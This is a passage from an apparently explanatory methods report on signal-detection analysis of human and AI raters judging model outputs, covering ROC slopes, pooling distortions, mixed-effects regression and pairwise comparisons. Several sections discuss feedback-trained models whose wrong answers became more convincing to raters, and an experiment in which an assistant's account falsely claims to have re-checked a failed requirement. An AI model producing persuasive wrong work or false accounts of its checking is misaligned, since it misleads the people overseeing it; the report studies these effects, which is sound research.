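The five ratings give four useful points on the ROC curve, since counting every rating as approval always puts both rates at 1. The d′ column shows how much a single-point analysis depends on the cut-off. The same ratings give a d′ of 1.25 if "50%" counts as a rejection and 1.51 if it counts as approval. Wen and colleagues' raters used a similar scale, so their ratings could be used to plot a curve for each version of the model.

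Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives the ratio of the widths. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves, the points of this z-ROC plot lie close to a straight line. Its slope, s, is the standard deviation for incorrect outputs divided by the standard deviation for correct ones, so a slope of 1 means equal widths. In the table, z(H) rises by 2.33 while z(F) rises by 1.49, so s is about 1.56 and impressions of incorrect outputs vary more. A study that treats errors as the signal would report the inverse, 0.64.

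With the slope known, d_a can replace d′:

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)].

d_a is the distance between the centres of the two curves, divided by the root mean square of their standard deviations. When s = 1, it equals d′. In the table, d_a is between 1.16 and 1.19 at all four cut-offs, while d′ nearly doubles. In the earlier example with the moving threshold, d_a is 1.18 in every row.

The area under the curve is the other replacement. Under the bell-curve assumption, putting d_a in place of d′ in the earlier formula gives 0.80. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them gives 0.79 without assuming any particular shape. The second figure is slightly lower because the straight lines run below the curve between the points.

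Researchers disagree about which replacement is better. Kornbrot analysed the ratings of four people who judged line lengths and found area measures the most consistent. Levi and colleagues warn that the straight-line area can itself change with the threshold. They prefer d_a, which led to false findings about 5% of the time in most of their bell-curve simulations, whether or not the curves were equally wide. It did worse when the impressions followed flat distributions.

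In a companion paper with the same title, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein tested the measures on real people in a large memory experiment. Everyone studied the items under the same conditions, but the researchers shifted people's thresholds by implying different shares of old items in the test. Only d_a kept the rate of false findings near 5%. This is good evidence for using d_a in memory research, though judgments of model outputs could depart from bell curves in other ways.

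Kornbrot points out that widths measured from ratings include any variation in the thresholds as well as variation in the impressions. If all the thresholds vary by the same amount, both curves widen and the slope moves toward 1, which makes the difference in widths look smaller than it is. If the thresholds for the most extreme ratings vary more than the others, the points no longer lie on a straight line.

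### How many judgments a stable fit needs

Levi and colleagues required at least three usable points in each condition and recommend that each participant complete closer to 128 trials per condition than 64. With 64 trials and 100 participants, the rate of false findings with d_a rose to about 10%, because the slopes were less accurate and the large sample made small errors statistically significant. Real raters may need more than 128 trials because, unlike simulated raters, they can get bored or change how they use the scale.

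Small samples give imprecise estimates of the ratio of widths. In a rough calculation, 64 correct and 64 incorrect outputs would give a 95% interval from about 22% below the estimate to 28% above it, even if researchers could observe impressions directly, so a ratio of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from equal widths. With the 200 outputs of each kind in the table, the interval around 1.56 would run from about 1.36 to 1.79 at best.

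Human studies of model outputs often collect far fewer judgments per person. The students in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, for example, judged eight answers in each condition. Researchers can reach the necessary total by pooling judgments from several raters, but differences in how those raters use the scale can distort the pooled curve.

A study of feedback training should also fit a separate slope for each version of the model. Levi and colleagues could reasonably average each participant's slopes over the two conditions because only the thresholds differed, but training changes the outputs. If it leaves fewer blatant errors and fewer very convincing ones, the curve for incorrect outputs becomes narrower. Raters would then approve fewer incorrect outputs at a strict threshold but more at a lenient one, and the two models' ROC curves could cross. A single d_a or AUC for each model would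 hide this, so the study should show both ROC curves.

### What language models show as detectors

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) fitted unequal-variance models to language models' judgments of their own answers. Three small open models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven settings of temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Cacioli used the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer in place of a rater's impression. Dividing these values into 20 bins gave the points of each ROC curve, much as confidence levels do for people.

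The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, ranging from about 0.52 to 0.84. By that measure, correct answers varied 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as incorrect ones, the opposite of what we would expect from the argument about blatant and subtle errors. Cacioli explains this by proposing that a model has learned some correct answers very well and others barely, while its wrong answers are best guesses with middling probabilities.

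However, the paper's two estimates of the ratio don't agree. Cacioli estimated it from the slope and also by maximum likelihood, and the two values should be about the same if the bell-curve assumption holds. For the model without instruction tuning, the slope on trivia questions was 0.78 but the maximum-likelihood estimate was 1.17, and a ratio above 1 would mean that incorrect answers varied more. For one of the instruction-tuned models, the two values were 0.63 and 0.88. Cacioli takes such gaps as a sign that the distributions are not quite bell curves. The evidence that the widths differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

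Neither estimate transfers directly to people. The models scored answers they had written, while a rater reads someone else's answer and can check it. Log-probability also reflects how natural the wording is to the model. When Cacioli had the models score reference answers, most received lower probabilities than the models' own mistakes, although the reference answers scored well above randomly chosen wrong answers. Raters may also find fluent mistakes convincing, but we can't estimate how much from a model's preference for its own phrasing.

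The answers were also short facts, which leave less room for partial or hidden errors than a program or a long argument. The gold labels were noisy too. Cacioli checked 1,200 verdicts and found a missed-match rate of 30.1% (a missed match is a correct answer that the automatic scoring marked wrong). Mixing correct answers into the incorrect group can change the width of its curve as well as its centre.

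### What a single pair can still settle

When a study reports only one hit rate and one false-positive rate for each model, readers can calculate d_a with several plausible slopes (s) and see whether the conclusion changes. For example, a rater's false-positive rate might rise from 20% to 40% while the hit rate rises from 60% to 80%. If correct and incorrect outputs vary equally (s = 1), the rater has become more lenient and sensitivity hasn't changed. If correct outputs vary 25% more than incorrect ones (s = 0.8), d_a rises from 1.02 to 1.15. If incorrect outputs vary 25% more (s = 1.25), d_a falls from 1.15 to 1.02. Readers therefore can't tell from these four rates alone whether sensitivity improved, worsened or stayed the same.

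A single pair of rates is more informative when the false-positive rate rises and the hit rate doesn't. Lowering the threshold makes raters approve more correct and incorrect outputs, whatever the widths or shapes of the curves, so it can't explain that pattern. Leaving sampling error aside, leniency alone therefore can't explain the results in the task-specific and programming arms of Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the reconstructed hit rates fell or stayed about the same. In the general arm, where the hit rate may have risen, leniency alone could explain the result only if correct outputs varied more than twice as much as incorrect ones.

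## What happened when other studies separated sensitivity from leniency?

Wen and colleagues' results point mainly to lost sensitivity, but researchers in other fields who looked at both rates have sometimes found that an apparent change in ability looked more like a change in threshold. Examples come from research on logical reasoning and, more contentiously, on games that teach people to spot fake news. In a 2026 experiment with model judges, the threshold became stricter, although the common worry had been leniency.

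### Believable conclusions

People accept invalid arguments more often when they already believe the conclusion, even when told to judge only whether it follows from the premises. Psychologists call this belief bias. For example, the argument "all mammals breathe air and dogs breathe air, so dogs are mammals" has a true conclusion but is invalid, because the same reasoning would make lizards mammals. Belief bias may also lead a rater to approve a faulty proof in maths if it reaches the answer they already expect.

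Researchers long measured belief bias by subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones. The gap is typically smaller when the conclusions are believable, so theorists tried to explain why believable conclusions make people reason less well. Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) objected that this subtraction measures reasoning ability only if the ROC curve is a straight line. If the curve is bowed, the gap shrinks as the threshold for accepting an argument moves away from the midpoint, even if reasoning ability stays the same.

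Suppose someone accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones when the conclusions are unbelievable. For believable conclusions, the same person lowers the threshold by one standard deviation and accepts 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates falls from 38 percentage points to 24, but d′ is 1 in both cases.

In three experiments, Dube and colleagues asked people whether syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion) were valid and how confident they were, which gave several points on each ROC curve. One experiment also varied the share of valid arguments. All the curves were bowed, and with measures that allowed for this, believable conclusions made people more lenient but no worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. *The neural correlates of belief bias*, a later commentary, also describes the traditional analysis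 as inappropriate.

Defenders of an older model, which predicts straight ROC curves, replied with their own reanalysis. They argued that the curve is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they did in most of the earlier studies, and that the older model fits those studies better. The dispute is partly about confidence scales, which can bend an otherwise straight curve because people may avoid the top of the scale even when they are certain that an argument is valid.

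Later work upheld the main finding but qualified it. According to the same commentary, Trippas and colleagues found in 2013 that believability consistently affected response bias. It also affected accuracy under certain conditions, such as when the syllogisms were complex, time was unlimited or the reasoners had higher cognitive ability. Their later hierarchical meta-analysis, which allows for differences between people and between studies, suggested that believability has no general effect on sensitivity but can affect it in some reasoners.

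A more lenient c could mean that people lower their threshold or that they find every argument with a believable conclusion stronger, valid or not. Witt and colleagues described the same ambiguity in visual illusions. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, compare these two explanations and, as their title indicates, favour the lower threshold. The conference version, *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, describes two experiments. Each person judged both believable and unbelievable conclusions in one experiment, but only one kind in the other. The second design answers the objection that people can't keep switching thresholds from one argument to the next.

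Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) point out that the problem with subtraction can arise in studies of memory, perception and lie detection as well as logic.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

In Bad News, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player poses as a fake-news publisher and gains followers by using six manipulation techniques. Go Viral! is a five-minute version about COVID-19. The games are meant to help players recognise manipulation later by exposing them to a small dose of it, much as a vaccine prepares the immune system.

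In the original studies, people rated true and fake news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing the games. Ratings of the fake items fell, and the researchers concluded that the games helped people spot misinformation. But Basol and colleagues (2020) didn't report the ratings of true items, and Maertens and colleagues (2021) left them out of their main analysis. Without those ratings, it's impossible to tell whether people judged the news better or just became more suspicious of all of it.

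In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five papers, including Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019). They treated true news as the signal and plotted ROC curves from the ratings. They measured sensitivity by the area under the curve, and leniency by an index that runs from −1 to 1 and, like c, is positive for strict responding. The table shows some of the results. For Maertens and colleagues, "After" is the average of four tests, the last given 13 weeks after the game.

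| Original study | Game | AUC, before → after | Strictness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | Bad News | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → +0.04 |
| Basol and colleagues | Bad News | 0.73 → 0.75 | +0.07 → +0.24 |
| Basol and colleagues | Tetris (control) | 0.70 → 0.71 | +0.03 → +0.07 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment | Bad News | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → +0.14 |
| Maertens and colleagues, first experiment | Tetris (control) | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |

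The largest study, with 13,564 players, is the only one in the table where AUC clearly rose. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the test items. The two true items were that President Trump wanted to build a border wall and that Brexit would happen in 2019. Players had rated them 6.10 out of 7 on average before the game, and few people would doubt such familiar news however suspicious they became. The fake items were more ambiguous, so players could easily become more suspicious of them. A test of raters could have the same problem if it used correct outputs that nobody would reject, because stricter raters would then look more discerning.

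Across all five papers, sensitivity improved by only 0.08 standard deviations more in the groups that played the games than in the control groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The game groups also shifted toward strictness by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control groups, which was statistically significant. However, the published test statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the sensitivity difference, so the games could still have had a modest benefit, and the paper's title is firmer than this result supports.

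When the ROC curve is bowed, a stricter threshold can by itself reduce belief in fake items more than belief in true ones, so this pattern, found in several studies, doesn't necessarily show better judgment. In the reasoning example above, moving from the lenient threshold to the stricter one lowers acceptance of invalid arguments by 38 points and of valid ones by only 24, with no change in d′. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare this to research on police lineups. Researchers had preferred to show witnesses one face at a time because it reduced false identifications more than correct ones. But when Mickes and colleagues (2012) plotted ROC curves, they found that witnesses told guilty and innocent suspects apart better when shown all the faces together.

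It isn't clear why the players became stricter. They may have learned from the test that most items were fake, since the trial by Basol and colleagues used 18 fake items out of 21. That can't explain the result for Go Viral!, whose test had equal numbers of true and fake items. Players may also have started to notice manipulation techniques in true news, where emotional headlines are common. In that case, both true and fake items would have become less convincing, and the players' thresholds might not have changed.

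#### The defenders' response

Several researchers from the original studies responded to the criticism in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). They added a short exercise after the game in which players rated news items and learned whether they were right. In six experiments, players who did the exercise were better at telling real news from misinformation than players who didn't, and in the four that took place inside the games, most of the gain came from real news. Those four didn't assign players at random, but the first two did, and the benefit was still there a week later. Feedback may therefore correct the excess suspicion, but the experiments compare the game with and without feedback, so they can't show whether the original game improved judgment.

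Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) gave the more direct reply in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Across 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, they found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford points out that all 33 experiments came from the defenders' research group. He finds the analysis rigorous and says it moved him back toward thinking that the training works, but adding participants would not remove a flaw shared by all the experiments. He suggests that unrealistic test items could be one such flaw. The Brexit and border-wall headlines show how that could happen.

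Independent tests have been less favourable. Four teams repeated Basol and colleagues' trial with more true tweets and found that Bad News lowered belief in true tweets as much, or almost as much, as in false ones. An Indian study had reported a clear improvement in discrimination, but it used different headlines before and after the game, always in the same order. When *Re-examining the bad news game* repeated the study with the order balanced, neither discrimination nor response bias changed significantly. The dispute continues, but both sides now measure discrimination and response bias separately.

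### Model judges and claimed checks

AI systems often submit their work with an account of how they checked it. A reviewer might trust the account and miss mistakes, or might become suspicious because there are more claims to verify. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five AI models as judges and no human raters. Two were Claude Opus models from Anthropic, and three were open-weight models from MiniMax, Google and Alibaba.

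The judges reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 compliance tasks. For example, a user might ask for a French restaurant in Nashville with a low price, good food and good service. The assistant would recommend one that met all three requirements or one that failed exactly one. The judge saw the candidates, some customer reviews and the recommendation, and had to accept or reject it. When the recommendation failed a requirement, the reviews always included one that revealed the failure.

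Chen and colleagues varied how much checking the assistant claimed to have done. The assistant gave no account, a four-step summary, or a longer account with a separate check of each requirement. A fourth version added a claim that the assistant had re-examined one requirement. For wrong recommendations, this was the requirement that the restaurant failed, so the claim was false. They also varied whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. Each judge saw every combination three times, giving 4,551 usable judgments in total.

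They count rejection as the positive response, so the table converts their rates to H and F and reverses the sign of c. The table covers unlabelled reviews and pools all five judges.

| Claimed checking | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 2.42 | +0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 2.25 | +1.12 |
| Check of each requirement | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.66 | +1.59 |
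| With the added claim | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 2.68 | +1.58 |

The judges were already strict when they saw no account, and claims of thorough checking made them stricter, raising the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. They almost never approved a wrong one. More caution would have made the problem worse, but someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the accounts had fooled the judges, and so tell them to be more careful or look for a more capable judge.

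The direction of the effect was hard to predict. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, more persuasive text was associated with more approvals of wrong answers, while in this study a more elaborate case for a recommendation led to fewer approvals of right ones. The size of the effect also varied between judges. The rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for the two Claude models.

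#### How secure is the flat d′?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the whole fall in accuracy comes from a change in the criterion. But d′ is very imprecise when judges approve almost no wrong recommendations. Each row of the table includes about 285 verdicts on wrong recommendations, and the published figures imply that about four, three, zero and zero of those verdicts were approvals.

The judges approved no wrong recommendations in the third row, so z(F) there depends entirely on the log-linear correction. One such approval would have lowered d′ from 2.66 to about 2.3. If the judges had kept approving four wrong recommendations while H fell to 0.40, d′ would have dropped to 1.9, which would have looked like a loss of sensitivity. The evidence that d′ was unchanged therefore depends on a drop of about four approvals.

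The figures for Qwen are harder to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' claim that d′ does not collapse in the judges that reject more correct recommendations. Their published criteria for Qwen match a judge that approved no wrong recommendations in either condition, and rejected 33 of 57 correct ones without an account and 55 of 57 with the fullest account. After the log-linear correction, those counts give a d′ of about 2.2 without an account and 0.7 with the fullest one. This drop doesn't prove that Qwen became less able to spot errors, because once F is zero, greater strictness can lower only H, which also lowers d′.

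The judges' reasons are better evidence that they could still recognise errors. When they rejected a wrong recommendation, they correctly named the failed requirement 98% of the time, and this share hardly changed with the amount of claimed checking. A judge that had started to reject everything would have named the wrong requirement much more often.

#### Why the judges rejected correct work

Much of the strictness had a sensible cause. When the reviews were unlabelled, about 60% of the mistaken rejections cited the difficulty of telling which restaurant a review described. Labels removed this complaint and cut Qwen's rejections of correct recommendations from 96% to 65% with the fullest account. But with labels and no account, Qwen rejected only 25% of correct recommendations, so claimed checking still made it stricter. The MiniMax and Google models showed the same pattern. In about half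 of the remaining mistaken rejections, the judge objected that one of the requirements was not confirmed by any review.

With unlabelled reviews, a detailed account reduced approvals of wrong recommendations from 1.4% to zero but increased rejections of correct ones by 21 percentage points. If right and wrong recommendations are equally common, this extra strictness is worthwhile only when approving a wrong recommendation does at least fifteen times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

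The experiment was also an easy test of whether claimed checking can hide an error, because the review that exposed the error was always on the screen. Wen and colleagues' raters had to find the evidence themselves, under time pressure, and an account of careful checking might well discourage people from looking for it. Chen and colleagues propose testing buried errors next, and that test would need human raters before its results could be applied to feedback training.

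## How should differences between raters and between items be handled?

Most of the hit rates and false-positive rates discussed so far average the verdicts of several raters on many different outputs. If the raters or outputs differ, this averaging can distort d′, and a larger experiment doesn't remove the distortion. The same problem arises in memory research, where Pratte and Rouder (2011) found that researchers almost always average over participants or test items, although both vary substantially.

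### Why pooling lowers d′

Suppose two raters each have a d′ of 1.5, but one is strict and the other is lenient. They judge the same number of correct and incorrect outputs.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.50 | +1.00 |
| Lenient rater | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Both, pooled | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

The pooled d′ is more than a third lower than either rater's own. The strict rater's misses lower the pooled H and the lenient rater's false positives raise the pooled F, so the pooled data look like they came from one rater who makes both kinds of mistake.

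If the criteria of a large group of raters follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and all have the same sensitivity, then

pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + σ²).

With σ = 1, a d′ of 1.5 becomes 1.06. The two raters above come out lower still because neither is near the middle.

Differences that stay the same throughout a study shrink d′ by the same factor before and after training, but the comparison is misleading if the differences change. If both raters had a c of 0 before training, and one moved to +1 and the other to −1 afterwards, pooled d′ would fall from 1.5 to 0.94 although neither rater lost sensitivity. That false drop of 0.56 is nearly as large as the reconstructed drop in the programming arm of Wen and colleagues' experiment.

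The argument that greater leniency can't raise F while H stays level holds for one rater but not for pooled data from a group. Suppose the same two raters start at c = 0, which gives an H of 77% and an F of 23%. If one rater's c then moves to −1.45 and the other's to +0.60, the pooled H is still 77%, but the pooled F rises to 42%.

Differences in raters' criteria probably don't explain the results of Wen and colleagues. In the task-specific arm, the reconstructed H after training was lower than F. Any rater with a positive d′ approves a larger share of correct outputs than of incorrect ones, so averaging such raters can't put H below F unless the lenient ones happened to get far more of the incorrect outputs. That is unlikely, because Wen and colleagues assigned problems to raters at random. In the programming arm, d′ fell by about two-thirds. For a wider spread of criteria (σ) to cause that,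 √(1 + σ²) would have had to triple. Even if the raters' criteria had been identical before training, σ would have had to reach 2.8, and about half of the raters would then have been approving nearly everything or nearly nothing. They would also have had to do this only with the trained model's programs, without knowing which those were. The general arm would need an even wider spread.

Differences between items cause similar distortions. Morey, Pratte and Rouder (2008), in *Problematic effects of aggregation in zROC analysis and a hierarchical modeling solution*, calculated two cases from exact probabilities, so the errors they found would persist in an experiment of any size. When half of the items had a criterion two units lower than the rest, pooling gave a d′ of 1.43 instead of the true 2.0. When half of the items had a d′ of 3 and half had a d′ of 1, the estimate from the whole ROC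 curve was 2.03, close to the true average, but the signal distribution seemed 39% wider than the noise distribution, even though the two were equally wide for every item. Unequal widths in pooled confidence ratings may therefore come partly from differences between items.

### Signal detection as a regression

Calculating d′ for each rater and averaging the results works in the two-rater example, but it ignores differences between items and discards the uncertainty in each rater's estimate. *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) describes the second problem as especially important when people complete different numbers of trials. The tutorial instead treats signal detection as a regression, a connection DeCarlo drew in 1998.

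Probit regression predicts z of the probability of a "yes", and z(H) and z(F) are exactly that for correct and incorrect outputs. Let C be +½ for a correct output and −½ for an incorrect one, and let T be 0 before feedback training and 1 after it. For one rater's verdict on one answer,

z(probability of approval) = b₀ + b₁C + b₂T + b₃CT + (u₀ + u₁C + u₂T + u₃CT) + (w₀ + w₂T).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
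| b₀ | Average leniency before training, which is −c |
| b₁ | Average d′ before training |
| b₂ | Average change in leniency, which is minus the change in c |
| b₃ | Average change in d′ |
| u₀, u₁ | How far this rater's leniency and d′ before training are from the averages |
| u₂, u₃ | How far this rater's changes in leniency and d′ are from the average changes |
| w₀ | How much more convincing than expected the starting model's answer to this question is |
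| w₂ | How much more than expected training changes how convincing the answer to this question is |

Without the u and w terms, z(H) = b₀ + ½b₁ and z(F) = b₀ − ½b₁ before training. Their difference, d′, is b₁, and half their sum with the sign reversed, c, is −b₀. After training, b₀ becomes b₀ + b₂ and b₁ becomes b₁ + b₃, so d′ changes by b₃ and c by −b₂.

For example, if H stays at 60% while F rises from 20% to 40%, b₂ is +0.29 and b₃ is −0.59. The value of b₂ depends on how C is coded. Statistical software often codes a two-way category as 0 and 1, which leaves b₃ the same but makes b₂ the change in z(F). In this example b₂ would be 0.59, and a reader who took it for the leniency shift would get twice the true figure.

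The u and w terms are random effects. The regression treats each kind as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width. If raters differ more in leniency after training, as in the two-rater example, u₂ captures that variation and b₃ stays at zero. The regression can also estimate whether effects are correlated. *Generalized linear mixed modeling of signal detection theory*, a thesis on memory, found that response bias and sensitivity were correlated, especially among items, a pattern that averaging over items would hide.

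A d′ from this regression is usually larger than one calculated from pooled rates, because it is measured in units of the variation left after removing differences between raters and items, so the two shouldn't be compared across studies. A developer who wants to know how many wrong answers will get past a group of raters needs the pooled rates, since the group's disagreements are part of the process. The regression coefficients b₁ and b₃ are needed to find out whether the typical rater can still tell right from wrong.

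### Why questions need random effects too

Researchers usually want to know how raters will handle new questions, not just the ones in the test. If the regression has random effects for raters only, it treats the chosen questions as the only ones that exist, and a few unusually misleading answers can make a change look more certain than it is. Morey and colleagues mention that in their earlier word-completion tests, item scores correlated at 0.7 between experiments with different participants and instructions. Such stable differences between items are unlikely to be noise, and testing more participants won't average them out.

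In a memory test, an experimenter can show the same word to one person as studied and to another as new, but a model output is either correct or incorrect for every rater. The question is therefore a more useful unit than the output, because it can have both correct and incorrect answers. However, for 200 of the 250 questions that Wen and colleagues used in each comparison, the two versions of the model were either both right or both wrong. These questions can't be used to estimate how much easier it is to tell right from wrong answers on one question than on another, which is why the equation above has no w₁ or w₃.

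Items may also share material. Dong and colleagues, who estimated sensitivity and criterion for language models deciding when to use a tool, asked many questions about each described situation. When they split their records in half at random, the reliability between halves was 0.959 for sensitivity and 0.991 for the criterion. When they kept all the questions about one situation in the same half, the figures fell to 0.906 and 0.973. They therefore computed every interval in the paper by resampling whole situations instead of single questions. The same method works for human raters and is simpler than a full regression. It makes the intervals more accurate but does not correct a pooled d′ that is too low.

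### Few judgments, few raters, few items

Random effects also help with raters who have judged few outputs. The regression pulls each rater's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when the rater has given fewer verdicts, an effect called partial pooling. Suppose the average d′ is 1.0, true values vary between raters with a standard deviation of 0.4, and two raters both have a measured d′ of 2.0. The adjusted estimate is about 1.8 for a rater who judged 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, but about 1.3 for one who judged ten of each, because luck could easily account for most of the gap between 2.0 and the average. A rater with no false positives also gets a finite estimate without any correction to the rates.

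Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated d′ separately for each person, without partial pooling, in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, an experiment on whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. The 786 participants worked in groups of three by text chat and then said whether each of their two teammates was an AI. Across all 1,572 judgments, they identified 31.7% of the AI teammates and mistook 27.6% of the humans for AI, which gives a d′ of 0.12 with an interval that includes zero. The individual d′ values averaged −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.70, and Yan and colleagues concluded that people were uniformly poor at the task.

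Two judgments per person are too few to support that conclusion. Someone who judged one AI and one human can only have got both right, got both wrong or given the same answer twice, so an individual d′ has three possible values, whatever the person's ability. The pooled rates are better evidence. If a tenth of the participants had been perfect detectors and the rest had guessed, the gap between the two rates would have been about ten percentage points, but it was four. A regression with random effects for participants would have estimated how much ability varied, with an interval that reflected the uncertainty from having only two judgments per person.

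Partial pooling can't make up for a shortage of raters or items. Suppose the change in d′ after training varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.5. With ten raters, the 95% margin of error on the average change is ±0.36 from that variation alone, even if each rater judges thousands of outputs. With 35 raters, it is ±0.17. Having too few items causes the same problem. Chen and colleagues' experiment on claimed checking had 4,551 judgments but only 19 tasks. If an effect on d′ varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin with 19 tasks is ±0.24, and adding model judges or repetitions won't reduce it.

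Small groups also make it hard to estimate the variation. With ten raters, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of leniency would run from 31% below the estimate to 83% above it, even if researchers could measure each rater's leniency exactly. For 19 items, the interval would run from 24% below to 48% above. If the estimate is too low, the analysis will understate the uncertainty in its results. Bayesian versions of the regression start from a prior, which is an assumption about the likely spread. With ten raters, the prior can noticeably affect the results, so researchers should try several.

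Morey and colleagues tested their own Bayesian version on larger samples, with 50 simulated people, 100 items and 200 repetitions. The true d′ was 2.0, the median estimate was 2.02, and the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. The people and items in that simulation differed only slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.2. In a harder test, the effect of studying varied much more and didn't follow a bell curve, but the estimated ratio of the two curves' widths was only 2.4% too low. These results are encouraging for a study of that size, but they don't cover one with ten raters.

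### What the per-rater tests in the main experiment show

Wen and colleagues knew they might have recruited a few people who were especially easy to mislead. To check, they compared each rater's error rate on the two versions of the model using a paired t-test, which tests whether the average change across raters differs from zero.

| Arm | Raters with more errors after training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
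| Task-specific | 71% | 0.003 |
| General | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 90% | 0.049 |

These results make it unlikely that a few susceptible raters produced the overall increase. Because the rater is the unit of the test, the results also give some reason to expect a similar increase among other raters recruited and screened in the same way. The programming result is the weakest of the three despite its 90%, which is nine of the ten raters. If the average rater's increase was close to the overall 14.4 points, a p-value of 0.049 implies a 95% interval from just above zero to about 29 points. The general arm's test must have left out some of the 35 raters, since no whole number out of 35 rounds to 76%.

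The t-test doesn't treat the questions as a sample. How much this matters depends on how many raters judged each output. If each output had one rater, differences between outputs would already be part of the differences between raters, and the test would roughly allow for them. If several raters judged the same output, one deceptive program could raise several raters' error rates at once, and the p-values would be too small. Wen and colleagues report how well raters' verdicts agreed, so at least some programs had more than one rater.

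An error rate also depends on both sensitivity and leniency, so the 90% could include programming raters who had only become more lenient. That is less likely in the text arms, where greater leniency alone would hardly have changed the error rate.

The regression could use all the verdicts together to estimate b₃, the average change in sensitivity, and the spread of u₃ would indicate whether nearly all raters lost sensitivity or only some did. Separate d′ values for each rater wouldn't show this. With one verdict per output, each of the 35 text raters would have judged about seven answers from each version, too few for a usable hit rate or false-positive rate. Fitting the regression requires the individual verdicts, labelled by rater and question.

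### The model as a unit

Even that regression would describe only the trained models in the experiment. Each arm compared one starting model with one trained version, so adding raters or questions can't show how much the effect would vary if someone repeated the training or began from a different model. A claim about feedback training in general requires a sample of trained models, with random effects for the models as well.

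*Represented but misread* (2026) asked language models to judge whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and calculated d′ and c for each model. Its summary inference used the model family as the unit. Models in one family often share training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models. The experiment also reversed the order of the two answer options and told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. Both changes should shift c but not d′, so a shift in d′ would mean something is wrong with the measure. Studies of human raters could use the same check.

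## What do pairwise preferences reveal about raters' sensitivity?

In most feedback training, raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, instead of approving answers one at a time. If exactly one answer is correct and the rater has to find it, the task is a two-alternative forced choice. Leniency doesn't affect the result, so the task measures sensitivity well but can't show how many wrong answers the rater would approve.

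### Why leniency cancels out

A rater who compares two outputs needs no approval threshold and can pick the one that makes the stronger impression. Lenient rater A, who approved 80% of correct outputs, and strict rater B, who approved 60%, both had a d′ of 1.09. So in a forced choice between a correct and an incorrect output, both would pick the correct one 78% of the time.

On average, the correct output's impression is stronger by d′. Each impression has a standard deviation of 1, so if the two vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The rater is right whenever that difference is positive, which gives

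d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct).

If raters pick the correct output in 65% of pairs, z(0.65) is 0.385 and d′ is 0.54. The same raters would be right only about 61% of the time if they judged a balanced set of outputs one at a time, even with a threshold midway between the two curves. A pair is easier because it gives the rater two pieces of evidence. A developer who switched from comparisons to approvals could mistake the drop from 65% to 61% for a loss of skill.

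The proportion correct in an unbiased forced choice also equals the area under the yes/no ROC curve (AUC), a result known as Green's area theorem. To see why, suppose an incorrect output makes an impression of strength x. The rater picks the correct output if its impression is stronger than x. The probability of this is the hit rate for a threshold at x, and averaging that hit rate over all incorrect outputs gives the AUC.

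The argument holds even if the rater's impressions don't follow bell curves of equal width. If they follow bell curves of different widths, √2 × z(proportion correct) gives d_a, so pairwise comparisons avoid the main weakness of a single hit rate and false-positive rate. But comparisons require an output to make the same impression alone as it does beside another. This may not hold if a disagreement between two proofs shows the rater which step to check.

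### Bias toward one position

Some raters favour the answer they read first. If the correct answer always comes first, a rater who always picks the first answer will be right every time. Randomising the order prevents this, but the bias still lowers the proportion correct, because position sometimes outweighs the rater's impression of the answers.

Experimenters can estimate the bias by showing the correct answer first in half of the pairs and second in the other half. Suppose that being first adds b to an answer's impression. Write P₁ for the share of first answers that the rater picks when the correct one is first, and P₂ for the share when it is second. Then

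z(P₁) = (b + d′)/√2 and z(P₂) = (b − d′)/√2,

so d′ = [z(P₁) − z(P₂)]/√2 and b = [z(P₁) + z(P₂)]/√2.

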